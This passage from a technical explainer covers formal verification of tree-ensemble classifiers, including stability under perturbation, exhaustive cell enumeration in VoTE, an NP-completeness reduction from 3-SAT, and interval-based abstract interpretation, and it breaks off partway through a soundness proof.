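# Formal verification of decision-tree ensembles with abstraction functions

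## Tree ensembles and the property to be verified

A tree ensemble is a machine-learning model that predicts by adding the outputs of several decision trees. The two common kinds are the random forest and the gradient boosting machine. Both suit tabular data, where each input is a row of named features, and the financial sector in particular uses them routinely (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026, *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*). Formal verification analyzes the trained trees themselves, either to prove that the model's predictions have a required property on a whole set of inputs or to find an input that breaks the property. Most work so far concerns the property that small changes to an input should not change the predicted class. The methods covered here use an abstraction function, which replaces the set of changed inputs with a simpler shape that encloses it.

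Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2019), in *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles*, observed that designers of safety-critical autonomous systems could not argue convincingly that machine-learned software was safe to operate. They intended their tool VoTE (Verifier of Tree Ensembles) to supply evidence for such arguments. Most research on verifying learned models had dealt with neural networks. Single decision trees seemed too easy to verify to be interesting, according to Urban and Miné (2021) in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, but this is not true of tree ensembles.

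### Decision trees as partitions

Each internal node of a decision tree compares one feature of the input with a fixed threshold, for instance x1 ≤ 5, and sends the input left or right depending on the result. The input ends at a leaf, which holds the tree's output. This output may be a single number or a tuple with one number per class.

Every test on the way to a leaf limits one feature from above or from below. The inputs that reach the leaf therefore form a box, a set that one interval per feature describes (some of the intervals may be unbounded). No input reaches two leaves and none reaches zero, so the boxes of a tree with k leaves cut the input space into k pieces without gaps or overlaps. If X₁, …, Xₖ are the boxes and y₁, …, yₖ the outputs at their leaves, the tree is the function

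t(x) = yᵢ whenever x lies in Xᵢ.

Zhao, Toda and Kitamura (2025), in *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles*, illustrate this with a model that decides on loans from income (0 to 1000), race (a code from 0 to 4) and age (0 to 100). Their first tree has three leaves. One covers all applicants with a race code of 2 or more, and the other two split the rest at an income of 300. The tree does not use age, so all three boxes span the full age range. An applicant with income 500, race code 1 and age 40 falls in the box [300, 1000] × [0, 2) × [0, 100], and the tree returns 0.85.

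Everything below assumes trees with one feature per test, which is the kind the usual software libraries build. Trees can also have tests that combine several features, but their leaves are generally not boxes.

### From trees to a classifier

A single tree tends to overfit, following its training data so closely that it does worse on new data. Ensembles counter this in two ways. A random forest trains each tree on a random part of the data and averages their outputs. A gradient boosting machine trains its trees one after another, each to correct the errors left by earlier trees, and sums their outputs. Boosted trees are usually shallower, with depths of about 2 to 10.

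For a verifier the history of training hardly matters, since it receives the finished trees. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani accordingly write both models in one form, for an ensemble of B trees:

f(x) = p(t₁(x) + t₂(x) + … + t_B(x)).

Here p is a post-processing function. In a random forest it divides the sum by B. In a gradient boosting machine it may leave the sum unchanged or turn it into probabilities. With two classes and a single score s, the sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) does this; with several classes, the softmax replaces each class score sᵢ with e^(sᵢ) divided by the total of all such terms. In the loan example, the other two trees return 0.70 and 0.72 for the same applicant. The sum is 2.27 and its sigmoid is about 0.91, which exceeds one half, so the model approves the loan. Some implementations also add a constant; scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, starts the boosted sum from a base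 prediction, which a verifier can treat as one more tree with a single leaf.

The classifier then picks the class with the largest score. None of these post-processing functions changes which score is largest, so the raw sum already determines the winner (for two classes, a sigmoid above one half corresponds to a positive sum). The rule for combining trees can change the winner, so a proof about one rule does not carry over to another. For example, if three trees choosing between classes A and B give A probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4, the average is about 0.57 and A wins. If each tree cast one vote instead, B would win by two to one. According to scikit-learn's *Ensemble methods*, the original random forests used voting, whereas scikit-learn averages the probabilities.

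A cell is a non-empty set containing all inputs that reach a given combination of leaves, one per tree. Each tree is constant on its boxes, so the ensemble is constant on each cell. A cell is an intersection of boxes, so it is also a box. The loan applicant's cell is [300, 600) × [0, 2) × [0, 50), and every applicant in it gets the same score.

### Stability on a perturbation set

The perturbation set P(x) of an input x contains all the changed versions of x on which the prediction is required to stay the same. An input is stable if the classifier C assigns the same class throughout:

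C(x′) = C(x) for every x′ in P(x).

This definition does not depend on the true class of x. If a classifier labels an image of a handwritten 4 as a 9, and still does so under every permitted change, the image is stable. An input is robust if it is stable and the classifier also labels it correctly. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani's 2019 definition of robustness requires only an unchanged output, whereas their 2021 paper, *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles*, also requires the output to equal the correct label.

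The usual perturbation set lets every feature move independently by at most a margin ε. Ranzato and Zanella (2020), in *Abstract Interpretation of Decision Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, write it as

P(x) = {x′ : |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ ε for every feature i},

which is a box with x at its centre and sides of length 2ε. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani use a strict inequality instead, which leaves out the faces of the box. That looks like pedantry, but a threshold can lie exactly on a face, and if pixels take only whole values a strict margin of 1 permits no change whatever. Not every perturbation set is a box, either: the rotated copies of a photograph do not form one.

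Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani explain that a classifier cannot be stable at every point of the input space, because a tiny change to a point beside the boundary between two classes can move it across. Verifiers therefore usually take a set of labelled test samples and examine the neighbourhood of each, and the results hold only for those neighbourhoods. Zhao and colleagues do study stability over the whole input space, but they count only predictions above a chosen confidence. Naik and colleagues study sensitivity, where the changes affect a selected group of features but the starting point may lie anywhere. Both problems are harder because they require a search of the whole input space.

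### Why testing is not enough

A single changed input that receives a different class proves that x is not stable. Testing changed inputs can prove that x is stable only if the tests include a point from every cell that meets P(x) and all of them receive the same class as x. Cells can be very small, so random tests can miss them. Suppose the classifier errs only in one cell, which covers a tenth of the permitted range in each of ten features. That cell occupies one part in ten billion of the perturbation set, and a million random draws have about one chance in ten thousand of hitting it. An adversary who has the trees can locate the cell from their thresholds.

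Checking every possible input is also infeasible. Images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, have 28 × 28 pixels, hence 784 features, with brightness values from 0 to 255. If each pixel may change by up to one grey level, Ranzato and Zanella count 3⁷⁸⁴, or about 10³⁷⁴, candidate images around a single test image. Their count includes images with pixel values below 0, but excluding these still leaves at least 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶.

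### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is sound if it never reports a property as proved when the property is false. It is complete if, given enough time, it decides every case. Soundness is essential because a "proved" from an unsound verifier gives no more assurance than a passed test. A sound but incomplete verifier may fail to prove stability for an input that is stable. If it reports a violation for such an input, Urban and Miné call this a false alarm.

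Rice's theorem implies that no automatic verification tool can be both sound and complete for computer programs in general. This limit does not apply to tree ensembles, because a trained ensemble has no loops, no memory, and finitely many leaves. Checking every combination of leaves would eventually show whether the property holds, but in practice this can take too long.

When stability fails, a good verifier also returns a counterexample, a concrete input in the verified set on which the property fails. Ranzato and Zanella give an example from their tool, silva. A random forest of 100 trees correctly classifies an MNIST image as a 7, but silva found a version of the image, with no pixel changed by more than one grey level, on which the classes 2 and 7 tie for the highest score. Whether a tie counts as a failure depends on how the classifier's output is defined. Ranzato and Zanella let a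 classifier return a set of classes, so {2, 7} differs from {7} and the image is unstable. If the classifier always returned exactly one class, the verdict would depend on how the software breaks ties.

Verification must also be sound for the program that actually runs, which rounds the numbers it adds. Urban and Miné warn that complete verifiers for neural networks typically ignore this rounding and assume exact real arithmetic. In the 2019 version of VoTE, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani handled rounding by copying the arithmetic of the libraries that trained the models. They used 32-bit numbers and summed the outputs of all trees before dividing. A library that divided each tree's output before adding could round differently, which could change a close decision.

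### Four rates for a test set

A verdict on one image says little about a model, so Ranzato and Zanella sort the samples of a test set by two questions: does the classifier get the sample right, and is the sample stable? The four possible answers give four rates, each a share of the whole test set. Here they are for a small random forest, five trees of depth at most 5, on the 10,000 MNIST test images with a margin of one grey level:

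| | Classified correctly | Misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | robustness, 18.0% | vulnerability, 2.2% |
| Not stable | fragility, 58.1% | breakage, 21.7% |

The name "vulnerability" is a little misleading, since it belongs to samples on which the classifier is consistently wrong.

Every sample falls in exactly one of the four fields, and the left-hand column contains exactly the correctly classified ones. Robustness plus fragility therefore equals accuracy, here 18.0% + 58.1% = 76.1%, so robustness can never exceed accuracy. The top row adds up to the share of stable samples, 20.2%.

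That distance can be large even in a model with high test accuracy. In Ranzato and Zanella's experiments, a random forest with 50 trees of depth at most 10 classified 94.4% of the digits correctly but was robust on only 30.2%, a fragility of 64.2%. A gradient boosting machine with the same number of trees and the same maximum depth had similar accuracy, 95.6%, but was robust on 94.0%.

Even a complete verifier may run out of time on some samples, so the rates can also have non-statistical error bars. Ranzato and Zanella allowed one second per sample, and for a forest of 50 trees with depth at most 25 they could report robustness only as 43.0% ± 1.5 percentage points. In *Formal Verification of Tree Ensembles against Real-World Composite Geometric Perturbations*, Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani later computed the same four rates for images under rotation or scaling combined with changes of lighting.

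### A small ensemble

An example small enough to work by hand will serve for the methods that follow. It has two features, x1 and x2, and three trees with one test each:

| Tree | Test | Output if the test holds | Output otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x1 ≤ 5 | +3 | −1 |
| 2 | x2 ≤ 6 | +1 | −1 |
| 3 | x1 ≤ 4 | −1 | +3 |

The ensemble adds the three outputs and predicts class A if the sum is positive and class B otherwise. A tie is impossible because all the outputs are odd, and three odd numbers never add up to zero.

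For the input (5, 5), the first test barely holds, so tree 1 gives +3. Since 5 ≤ 6, tree 2 gives +1. The third test fails because 5 > 4, so tree 3 gives +3. The sum is 3 + 1 + 3 = 7, so the prediction is class A.

If both features can now vary by up to 2, the perturbation set is the box [3, 7] × [3, 7]. All three thresholds lie inside it, so each tree gives its higher output in one part of the box and its lower output in another. The true class of (5, 5) is not given, so the question is only whether the prediction is stable, that is, whether the sum is positive at every point in the box or some point is classified as B.

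## Exhaustive enumeration and why it fails in high dimensions

The most direct way to determine whether (5, 5) is stable is to check the ensemble's output on every cell that intersects the perturbation set. *Formal Verification of Random Forests in Safety-Critical Applications* (Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2018) presented a tool that does this, VoRF (Verifier of Random Forests). Its successor, VoTE, also handles gradient boosting machines.

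### Walking through the leaf combinations

The method starts with a box, which may be the whole input space or the perturbation set of one sample, and a running sum of zero for every class. It then walks down the first tree. Each test splits the current box in two at its threshold, and the method follows one piece. At a leaf, it adds the leaf's output to the running sum and carries the current piece into the next tree. After the last tree, it applies the post-processing function to get the ensemble's output on the remaining piece, which is one cell or the part of a cell inside the starting box. If this output violates the property, the verifier stops and returns the cell with its output as a counterexample. Otherwise it goes back to the most recent test with an unexplored piece.

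Sometimes a cut leaves one of the pieces empty. For example, a box in which x1 > 5 contains no point with x1 ≤ 4. The method drops an empty piece immediately, along with all the leaf combinations that later trees would have produced from it. If a leaf in the first tree and a leaf in the second have no point in common, and 23 trees with 1,024 leaves each remain, dropping that one piece removes 1,024²³ combinations.

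The small ensemble has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 leaf combinations. On the box [3, 7] × [3, 7] they come out as follows:

| Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Inputs in the box | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | +1 | −1 | [3, 4] × [3, 6] | 3 |
| +3 | +1 | +3 | (4, 5] × [3, 6] | 7 |
| +3 | −1 | −1 | [3, 4] × (6, 7] | 1 |
| +3 | −1 | +3 | (4, 5] × (6, 7] | 5 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | none | (−1) |
| −1 | +1 | +3 | (5, 7] × [3, 6] | 3 |
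| −1 | −1 | −1 | none | (−3) |
| −1 | −1 | +3 | (5, 7] × (6, 7] | 1 |

Two combinations are empty because they require x1 to be both above 5 and at most 4. The remaining six are cells, and all have positive sums. Every point in the box therefore receives class A, and (5, 5) is stable. The empty combinations are the only ones with negative sums, so a verifier that did not drop them would report a violation that no input can cause.

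The order of the trees affects how much work the method does. It finds the contradiction between trees 1 and 3 twice in the order 1, 2, 3, once for each leaf of tree 2, but would find it only once in the order 1, 3, 2. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani left the choice of tree order to future work.

### Two limits on the number of cells

The method's running time depends mainly on the number of cells. Each cell belongs to one combination of leaves, so the number of cells is at most the product of the trees' leaf counts, k₁ · k₂ · … · k_B. This product, the leaf limit, equals 2^(d·B) for B full trees of depth d.

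The thresholds give another limit. Suppose the trees together use mᵢ distinct thresholds on feature i. These cut the axis of that feature into mᵢ + 1 intervals, and the cuts on all n features divide the input space into a grid of

(m₁ + 1) · (m₂ + 1) · … · (mₙ + 1)

boxes. Within one box of the grid, every test in every tree has the same result at all points, so all the points reach the same leaves. Each grid box thus lies inside a single cell, and there cannot be more cells than grid boxes. In the small ensemble x1 has two thresholds and x2 has one. This grid limit is therefore (2 + 1) · (1 + 1) = 6, the exact number of cells, whereas the leaf limit is 8.

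In *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) used graph theory to derive matching limits. They showed that for K trees with at most n leaves each and d features, exact verification takes time of order nᴷ or (2Kn)ᵈ, whichever is smaller. If d is fixed, the second expression is polynomial in the size of the model. Verifying a single tree takes only time proportional to its size.

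A full tree of depth 10 has 1,024 leaves and 1,023 tests. With 25 such trees, the leaf limit is 2²⁵⁰, or about 10⁷⁵. The trees contain 25,575 tests in total. The grid limit is largest when these tests all have different thresholds and are spread evenly over the features. With six features, that gives about 4,260 thresholds per feature and at most about 6 × 10²¹ cells. The grid limit is still enormous, but it grows much more slowly as trees are added. A 26th tree would multiply the leaf limit by 1,024 and raise the grid limit by only 27%.

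With 784 pixels, the same tests come to about 33 thresholds per pixel. The grid limit is then around 10¹²⁰⁰, which is useless because the leaf limit is only 10⁷⁵. For full trees of equal size with evenly spread tests, the two limits are equal when there are as many trees as features, and the grid limit is smaller only when there are more trees than features. The grid limit therefore becomes the smaller one at the seventh tree with six features, and at the 785th with 784.

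Both are upper limits, and the true number of cells depends on how many combinations are empty. Chen and colleagues show in a lemma that if every two boxes in a collection overlap, all of them share a common box. A combination can therefore be empty only if two of its leaves contradict each other. This requires both trees to test the same feature, with one leaf covering only values below some threshold and the other only values above an equal or higher one.

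A rough model shows how rare contradictions between leaves become. Two leaves at depth 10 have ten tests on each path, which gives 100 pairs of tests. If every test picks its feature at random, an average of about 17 pairs share a feature when there are six features, but only 0.13 when there are 784 pixels. A pair that shares a feature is contradictory in only about one case in four, because the two conditions must point in opposite directions and have their thresholds in the wrong order. A combination of one leaf from each of five trees contains ten pairs of leaves, so it has on average 10 × 0.13 / 4 ≈ 0.32 contradictions. At least 68% of the 2⁵⁰ combinations are therefore non-empty, which leaves more than 7 × 10¹⁴ cells.

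Real trees tend to split on informative pixels, so they share features more often than this model assumes. Enumeration is still infeasible, because even if pruning removed all but one in a million of the combinations of 25 full trees, about 10⁶⁹ would remain.

### Six features against 784 pixels

Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani tested VoTE on one problem of each kind, on a desktop computer with a Core i5 processor. In the first, the ensemble predicts whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide. The six features cover the distance between the vehicles, the second vehicle's speed and starting direction, and the rotation speeds of both. A simulator generated 30,000 training samples and 3,000 test samples. Each feature could change by up to 0.05, and most were scaled to between 0 and 1.

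The second problem was classifying MNIST digits, with 15% of the 70,000 images set aside for testing. The margin was one grey level, but the tool could not have handled all pixels varying at once. Changes were therefore limited to a window of 5 × 5 pixels, which was moved across the image one pixel at a time. This gives 24² = 576 positions (the paper counts 23²). By the paper's count, each position has 2²⁵ noisy images, which makes roughly 2³⁴ per digit instead of 2⁷⁸⁴.

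The table gives some of the results. The times are for the whole test set under each of two rules. VoRF's rule always follows the left branch first, and VoTE's follows the branch with the smaller piece of the box first.

| Problem | Model | Trees | Maximum depth | Accuracy | Robustness | Left branch first | Smaller piece first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | Random forest | 25 | 10 | 90.0% | 50.3% | 422 s | 286 s |
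| Collision | Random forest | 25 | 20 | 94.5% | 29.6% | 5,499 s | 2,520 s |
| Collision | Gradient boosting | 25 | 15 | 96.0% | 33.8% | 618 s | 511 s |
| Digits, 5 × 5 window | Random forest | 25 | 10 | 94.2% | 74.8% | 10,724 s | 1,217 s |
| Digits, 5 × 5 window | Random forest | 25 | 20 | 96.4% | 83.7% | 17,360 s | 1,552 s |
| Digits, 5 × 5 window | Gradient boosting | 300 | 5 | 95.7% | 68.6% | 18,829 s | 1,551 s |

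The method is practical for the collision problem, where the largest random forest took 42 minutes for 3,000 samples. The growth in running time also fits the grid limit. In the 2018 experiments, forests of depth 10 with 10, 15, 20 and 25 trees took 1, 11, 84 and 449 seconds, so each additional five trees multiplied the time by a smaller factor (11, then about 8, then about 5). With six features, the grid limit grows by factors of about 11, 6 and 4 over the same steps, while the leaf limit would grow by a factor of 2⁵⁰ at each step.

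In those experiments, adding trees increased the runtime more than deepening them. An ensemble of 10 trees of depth 20 took 3 seconds, while one of 25 trees of depth 10 took 449 seconds. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani point to the maximum number of leaf combinations, which is 2²⁰⁰ for the first ensemble and 2²⁵⁰ for the second.

Boosted ensembles had fewer cells and were faster to verify than random forests with the same number of trees and the same depth. Much of this difference probably comes from CatBoost, the library used for the boosted models, which by default applies the same test at every node on a level. A CatBoost tree of depth 10 therefore has at most 10 different tests instead of 1,023. For 25 such trees on six features, this lowers the grid limit from 6 × 10²¹ to about 6 × 10⁹.

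Following the smaller piece first made verification 1.3 to 2.5 times faster for the collision forests and 4.2 to 11.2 times faster for the digit forests. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani attribute the gain to meeting empty pieces earlier. This can hardly be the whole explanation, since a proof has to cover every cell regardless of the search order. The order matters more when a counterexample exists and the search can stop as soon as it finds one. Consistent with this, the new rule made verification at most 1.2 times faster on a property that all the boosted collision models satisfied, where no search could stop early.

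Training for robustness made verification slower. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani had trained the collision models only on noiseless examples, so they added 750,000 noisy copies to the training data. Robustness rose by up to 10.5 percentage points for the random forests but fell slightly for the deepest boosted models. Verification time for the largest forest rose from 2,520 to 53,387 seconds, almost 15 hours. The forests trained without noise had many branches that ended before the maximum depth, so there were fewer combinations to explore.

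The digit results need more caution because the window weakens the property being verified. It turns a problem with 784 features into up to 576 problems with 25 features each, because a test on a pixel outside the window has only one possible result. If each of the 25 pixels has one threshold within the margin, the grid limit is 2²⁵, about 34 million cells per window, and pruning then has a real effect. But an image counts as robust in the table even if changing two pixels on opposite sides of the digit would alter its class. It is hard to say exactly how much this matters. Ranzato and Zanella's forest of 50 trees with depth at most 10 was about as accurate as the 25-tree forest of depth 10 in the table, but it was robust on only 30.2% of the digits when all pixels could change, compared with 74.8% here. The two forests differ in size and training, so the gap is not due to the window alone.

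In another experiment, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani had the tool count every cell in the input space, without the window, for ensembles of depth 10. For the collision models, the count grew exponentially with the number of trees, though at a falling rate, and stayed far below the leaf limit. For the digit models, the growth showed no sign of slowing. The tool finished with four trees, but they stopped the run with five after 72 hours. One more tree of depth 10 can multiply the number of cells by 1,024, so a run that takes an hour for four trees can take six weeks for five. They give the explanation derived above, that trees trained on many features have few features in common, so few combinations are empty.

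Another experiment used VoTE to check that every predicted probability lies between 0 and 1 for all possible inputs. For random forests, this took a few seconds at most because a quickly computed bound on the output made enumeration unnecessary. The bound was too loose for the boosted models, so VoTE fell back on enumerating cells, which took 8,750 seconds for 25 boosted trees of depth 15 on the collision problem. On the digits problem, VoTE could not complete the proof, even though the softmax function guarantees the property by definition.

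### A reduction from 3-SAT

There are better algorithms than enumeration, but none can run in polynomial time on every ensemble unless P = NP. In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) proved that even the simplest question, whether an ensemble f with a single score has any input x with f(x) > 0, is NP-complete.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. The question about f is in NP because the evidence is an input x with a positive score, which can be checked by running the trees on x. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP translates into it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for one NP-complete problem would solve every problem in NP in polynomial time, and most computer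 scientists believe that no such algorithm exists (the conjecture P ≠ NP).

To prove that a problem in NP is NP-complete, it is enough to translate a known NP-complete problem into it. Kantchelian and colleagues used 3-SAT. An instance of 3-SAT is a list of clauses such as "a or not b or c", each joining three variables or their negations with "or". The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true.

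The translation gives each variable its own feature, and a value above 0.5 means true. Each clause becomes a small tree with three tests, one per variable. For "a or not b or c", the tree first tests whether a is above 0.5. If it is, the clause is true and the path ends in a leaf with output +1. If not, the tree tests b, and a value of at most 0.5 leads to +1. Otherwise it tests c, and a value above 0.5 leads to +1. The clause fails only on the remaining path, where a is false, b is true and c is false. The leaf on that path outputs −m, where m is the number of clauses.

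If an assignment makes all m clauses true, each tree adds +1 and the sum is m. If it makes at least one clause false, the sum is at most −m + (m − 1) = −1, since the other trees cannot make up for the loss. So f(x) > 0 for some x exactly when the clauses have a common solution. Take the three clauses

- a or not b or c
- not a or b or c
- a or b or not c

When all three variables are false, every clause is true and the sum is 3. When only b is true, the first clause is false and the sum is −3 + 1 + 1 = −1.

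The same construction applies to stability on a box. The ensemble predicts class A for a positive score and class B otherwise. The sample has every feature equal to 0.5, with a perturbation margin of 0.5, so its perturbation set contains every assignment. The sample itself represents the all-false assignment, which is easy to check. If that assignment satisfies the clauses, the 3-SAT problem is solved. Otherwise, the sample has class B and is stable exactly when the clauses have no solution. A complete verifier that always finished in polynomial time would therefore solve 3-SAT in polynomial time. On such an ensemble, VoTE's enumeration amounts to trying truth assignments, of which there are 2ⁿ for n variables.

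A counterexample is quick to check, but a proof of stability has to rule out every assignment as a counterexample, and no known method keeps such proofs short in every case.

### What the hardness result covers

Every tree in the reduction has only four leaves, so keeping the trees small does not remove the difficulty. Later work has separated the effect of tree size from that of the number of trees. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) studied whether a prediction stays the same when some features keep their values and the others may take any value, which amounts to stability on a special perturbation set. For k trees with at most m leaves each, they give an algorithm with a running time of order mᵏ, which is polynomial for any fixed k. They also show that, under a standard assumption, no algorithm can run in time g(k) · sizeᶜ, where c is a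 constant that does not depend on k. In *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern for ensembles that decide by majority vote. Their algorithm does achieve a running time of this form if g may depend on both the number and the size of the trees. Bassan and colleagues conclude that a few deep trees are easier to analyze than many shallow ones, which agrees with the 3 and 449 seconds measured in 2018.

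The difficulty of verification also depends on the shape of the perturbation set. According to *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024), verification remains NP-complete even for ensembles of decision stumps, trees with a single test, when the limit on the change is an arbitrary Lₚ norm (a measure of the total change, such as the sum of the changes to all features). Stumps are hard to verify only when the features share a limit like this. In a box, every feature has its own margin, so a verifier can split the sum of stumps into one function per feature, find the lowest value of each separately and add them up. The three trees of the small ensemble are all stumps, so checking even six cells was more work than necessary.

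NP-completeness is a worst-case result. If P ≠ NP, every complete verifier will need more than polynomial time on some family of ensembles, and faster computers or cleverer pruning will not change this. The result does not establish whether training produces ensembles like these. Kantchelian and colleagues make this reservation right after the proof, and their own exact method, based on integer programming, ran in acceptable time on the common models they tried. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) cites a sensitivity verifier that scales to ensembles of 800 trees. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) describes exact verification as generally possible for tree models despite the computation it requires, unlike for state-of-the-art neural networks.

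The result also concerns arbitrary ensembles. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023) note in *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* that it does not exclude restricted classes that a verifier can handle in polynomial time, and they train ensembles of one such class. They report that earlier evaluations of unrestricted ensembles did not always finish within reasonable time and memory limits, so the published robustness figures were partly estimates.

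NP-completeness does not explain VoTE's failure on the digits. Enumeration takes polynomial time for a fixed number of trees, and the run that Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani stopped after three days had only five trees. Five trees with 1,024 leaves each allow 1,024⁵ combinations of leaves, about 10¹⁵, and counting all cells requires visiting every one that is not empty. A stability proof does not require this count. It only has to show that no cell in the perturbation set has the wrong class, and a single bound on the scores can sometimes show this for many cells at once. The hardness result also does not apply to a sound verifier that may leave some cases undecided.

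## Abstraction functions and bounds on the output

The idea of bounding the scores on many cells at once comes from abstract interpretation, a theory for analyzing computer programs without running them. Cousot and Cousot (1977), in *Abstract interpretation*, presented the theory as a unified approach to analysis techniques that had seemed unrelated. Such an analysis replaces the exact set of values a variable can take with a simpler description that covers all of them, then calculates with the descriptions. The aviation industry already uses this kind of analysis. Urban and Miné report that Astrée, an analyzer built on the theory, checks programs of a few million lines for run-time errors with very few false alarms.

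Ranzato and Zanella based silva on abstract interpretation. They objected that VoTE was not designed this way and had no formal proof that its algorithm was sound and complete. In their 2021 paper, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani restated VoTE in terms of abstract interpretation.

### Intervals in place of sets

Suppose a variable can take the values 1, 2 and 6. The abstraction function α maps this set to the smallest interval that encloses it:

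α({1, 2, 6}) = [1, 6].

The concretisation function γ maps an interval back to the set of all numbers in it. So γ([1, 6]) contains 1, 2 and 6, but also 3, 4.5 and every other number between 1 and 6. Going from a set to its interval and back can add values but never loses any:

X ⊆ γ(α(X)) for every set X.

This condition makes the interval safe to use in proofs. Every number in [1, 6] is below 7, so the variable's possible values, 1, 2 and 6, are too. The variable also never equals 4, but we cannot prove this from the interval, because the interval contains 4. An analysis that warned of a possible 4 would raise a false alarm.

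The *Tutorial on Static Inference of Numeric Invariants* gives the example of a program that reads a number x between −10 and 10 and, unless x is 0, divides x by its absolute value. The program never divides by zero, but an interval analysis reports that it might, because any interval that covers both the negative and the positive values of x also covers 0.

With several features, α encloses each feature separately, so the result is a box. The perturbation set of (5, 5) in the small ensemble is already the box [3, 7] × [3, 7], so α loses no precision. If the two features can only change by the same amount, the perturbation set is the diagonal line from (3, 3) to (7, 7), but α still maps it to the same square. The square contains points that are not on the line, such as (3, 7), and a counterexample found there would be spurious. The boxes for rotated images also contain such points, because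 a rotation changes many pixels together.

### Galois connections

Many intervals can enclose the same set X, and we cannot always rank them. If a variable ranges over [1, 9], one sound analysis may return [0, 9] and another [1, 10], and neither interval contains the other. The best answer is the interval that lies inside every other enclosing interval. It always exists because an intersection of intervals is an interval, so intersecting all the intervals that enclose X gives the smallest one. Some other shapes lack this property. For example, a disc has no smallest enclosing polygon, because we can always cut off a corner and get a smaller polygon that still encloses the disc.

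A Galois connection is a pair of maps α and γ in which α always picks this best answer. Write a ⊑ b if the interval a lies inside the interval b. The maps form a Galois connection if, for every set X and every interval a,

α(X) ⊑ a exactly when X ⊆ γ(a).

For X = {1, 2, 6} and a = [0, 8], both sides are true. For a = [1, 5], both are false because 6 lies outside the interval. Setting a = α(X) makes the left side true, so the right side is also true and X ⊆ γ(α(X)), which is the safety condition above. Setting X = γ(a) makes the right side true, so the left side gives α(γ(a)) ⊑ a.

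The definition in Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani's 2021 paper requires α(γ(a)) = a, whereas a Galois connection requires only α(γ(a)) ⊑ a. A Galois connection that satisfies this equality is called a Galois insertion, and no two of its abstract values stand for the same set. Intervals satisfy the equality as long as the empty set has a single representation. A tool that stored [9, 2] and [8, 3] as two different empty intervals would violate it, but could still have a Galois connection.

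The 2021 definition also omits the requirement, implicit in "exactly when", that a larger set never gets a smaller interval. Without it, a map that sends {1, 2} to [0, 100] can pass both of the paper's conditions, even though [1, 2] is tighter. Neither difference makes VoTE unsound, because a property proved for the enclosing box also holds for X whenever X ⊆ γ(α(X)).

The 2021 paper also uses the symbol ⊓ for intersection but calls the operation a join, where the usual word is meet. The meet of two intervals, written ⊓, is the largest interval inside both, so the meet of [3, 7] and [5, 9] is their intersection, [5, 7]. The join, written ⊔, is the smallest interval that contains both, and it can add values. Miné, in *Abstract Interpretation II*, gives the example of [0, 0] and [2, 2], whose join [0, 2] also contains 1.

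### Evaluating an ensemble on a box

To calculate with boxes, a verifier needs a version of the ensemble f that takes a box and returns an interval for each score. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani call such a version, f̂, conservative if

f(x) ∈ γ(f̂(α(X))) for every set X and every x in X.

In other words, the intervals computed from the box must contain the actual scores of every input in the set. For a tree ensemble, the computation has three steps:

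1. In each tree, find the leaves that inputs in the box can reach. Starting from the root, the verifier goes left at a test xᵢ ≤ k if the box has a point with xᵢ ≤ k, and right if it has a point with xᵢ > k. If both are true, it follows both branches.
2. For each class, take the smallest and the largest output among these leaves.
3. Add up the smallest outputs of all trees, and likewise the largest.

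For a box b and a class j, this gives

Lⱼ(b) = Σₜ min yⱼ and Uⱼ(b) = Σₜ max yⱼ,

where the sums run over the trees t, and the minimum and maximum run over the outputs y of the leaves of t that b reaches. The interval [Lⱼ(b), Uⱼ(b)] is the conservative output bound for class j. For a random forest, the verifier divides both ends by the number of trees.

Inputs in the box [3, 7] × [3, 7] can reach both leaves of every tree in the small ensemble. Tree 1 contributes [−1, 3], tree 2 [−1, 1] and tree 3 [−1, 3], which add up to the bound [−3, 7]. This interval contains both positive and negative numbers, so it does not settle whether (5, 5) is stable. Enumeration showed that it is, with a lowest score of 1.

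A smaller margin gives a tighter bound. If both features can vary by 0.9, the box is [4.1, 5.9] × [4.1, 5.9]. The second test now always holds and the third always fails, so trees 2 and 3 contribute +1 and +3. Tree 1 still contributes [−1, 3], so the bound is [3, 7], which proves that every input in the box gets class A. If the margin is exactly 1, the box includes points with x1 = 4, where tree 3 outputs −1. The bound then widens to [−1, 7] and is inconclusive. With Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani's strict inequality, x1 would stay above 4 and the bound would still be [3, 7].

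The computation visits each leaf at most once. B full trees of depth d have B · 2ᵈ leaves, so the amount of computation grows only linearly with the number of trees. An ensemble of 25 trees of depth 10 has 25,600 leaves but about 10⁷⁵ combinations of leaves. With ten classes, as in MNIST, the verifier reads at most 256,000 numbers.

### Why the bound is sound

Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani proved in 2019 that the bound is sound when each tree's minimum and maximum are taken over all its leaves. The same argument works for the reachable leaves of a box b. It starts with any input x in b and any class j.

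1. In each tree, x reaches exactly one leaf. Since x lies both in b and in the box of that leaf, the leaf is among those the verifier has found.
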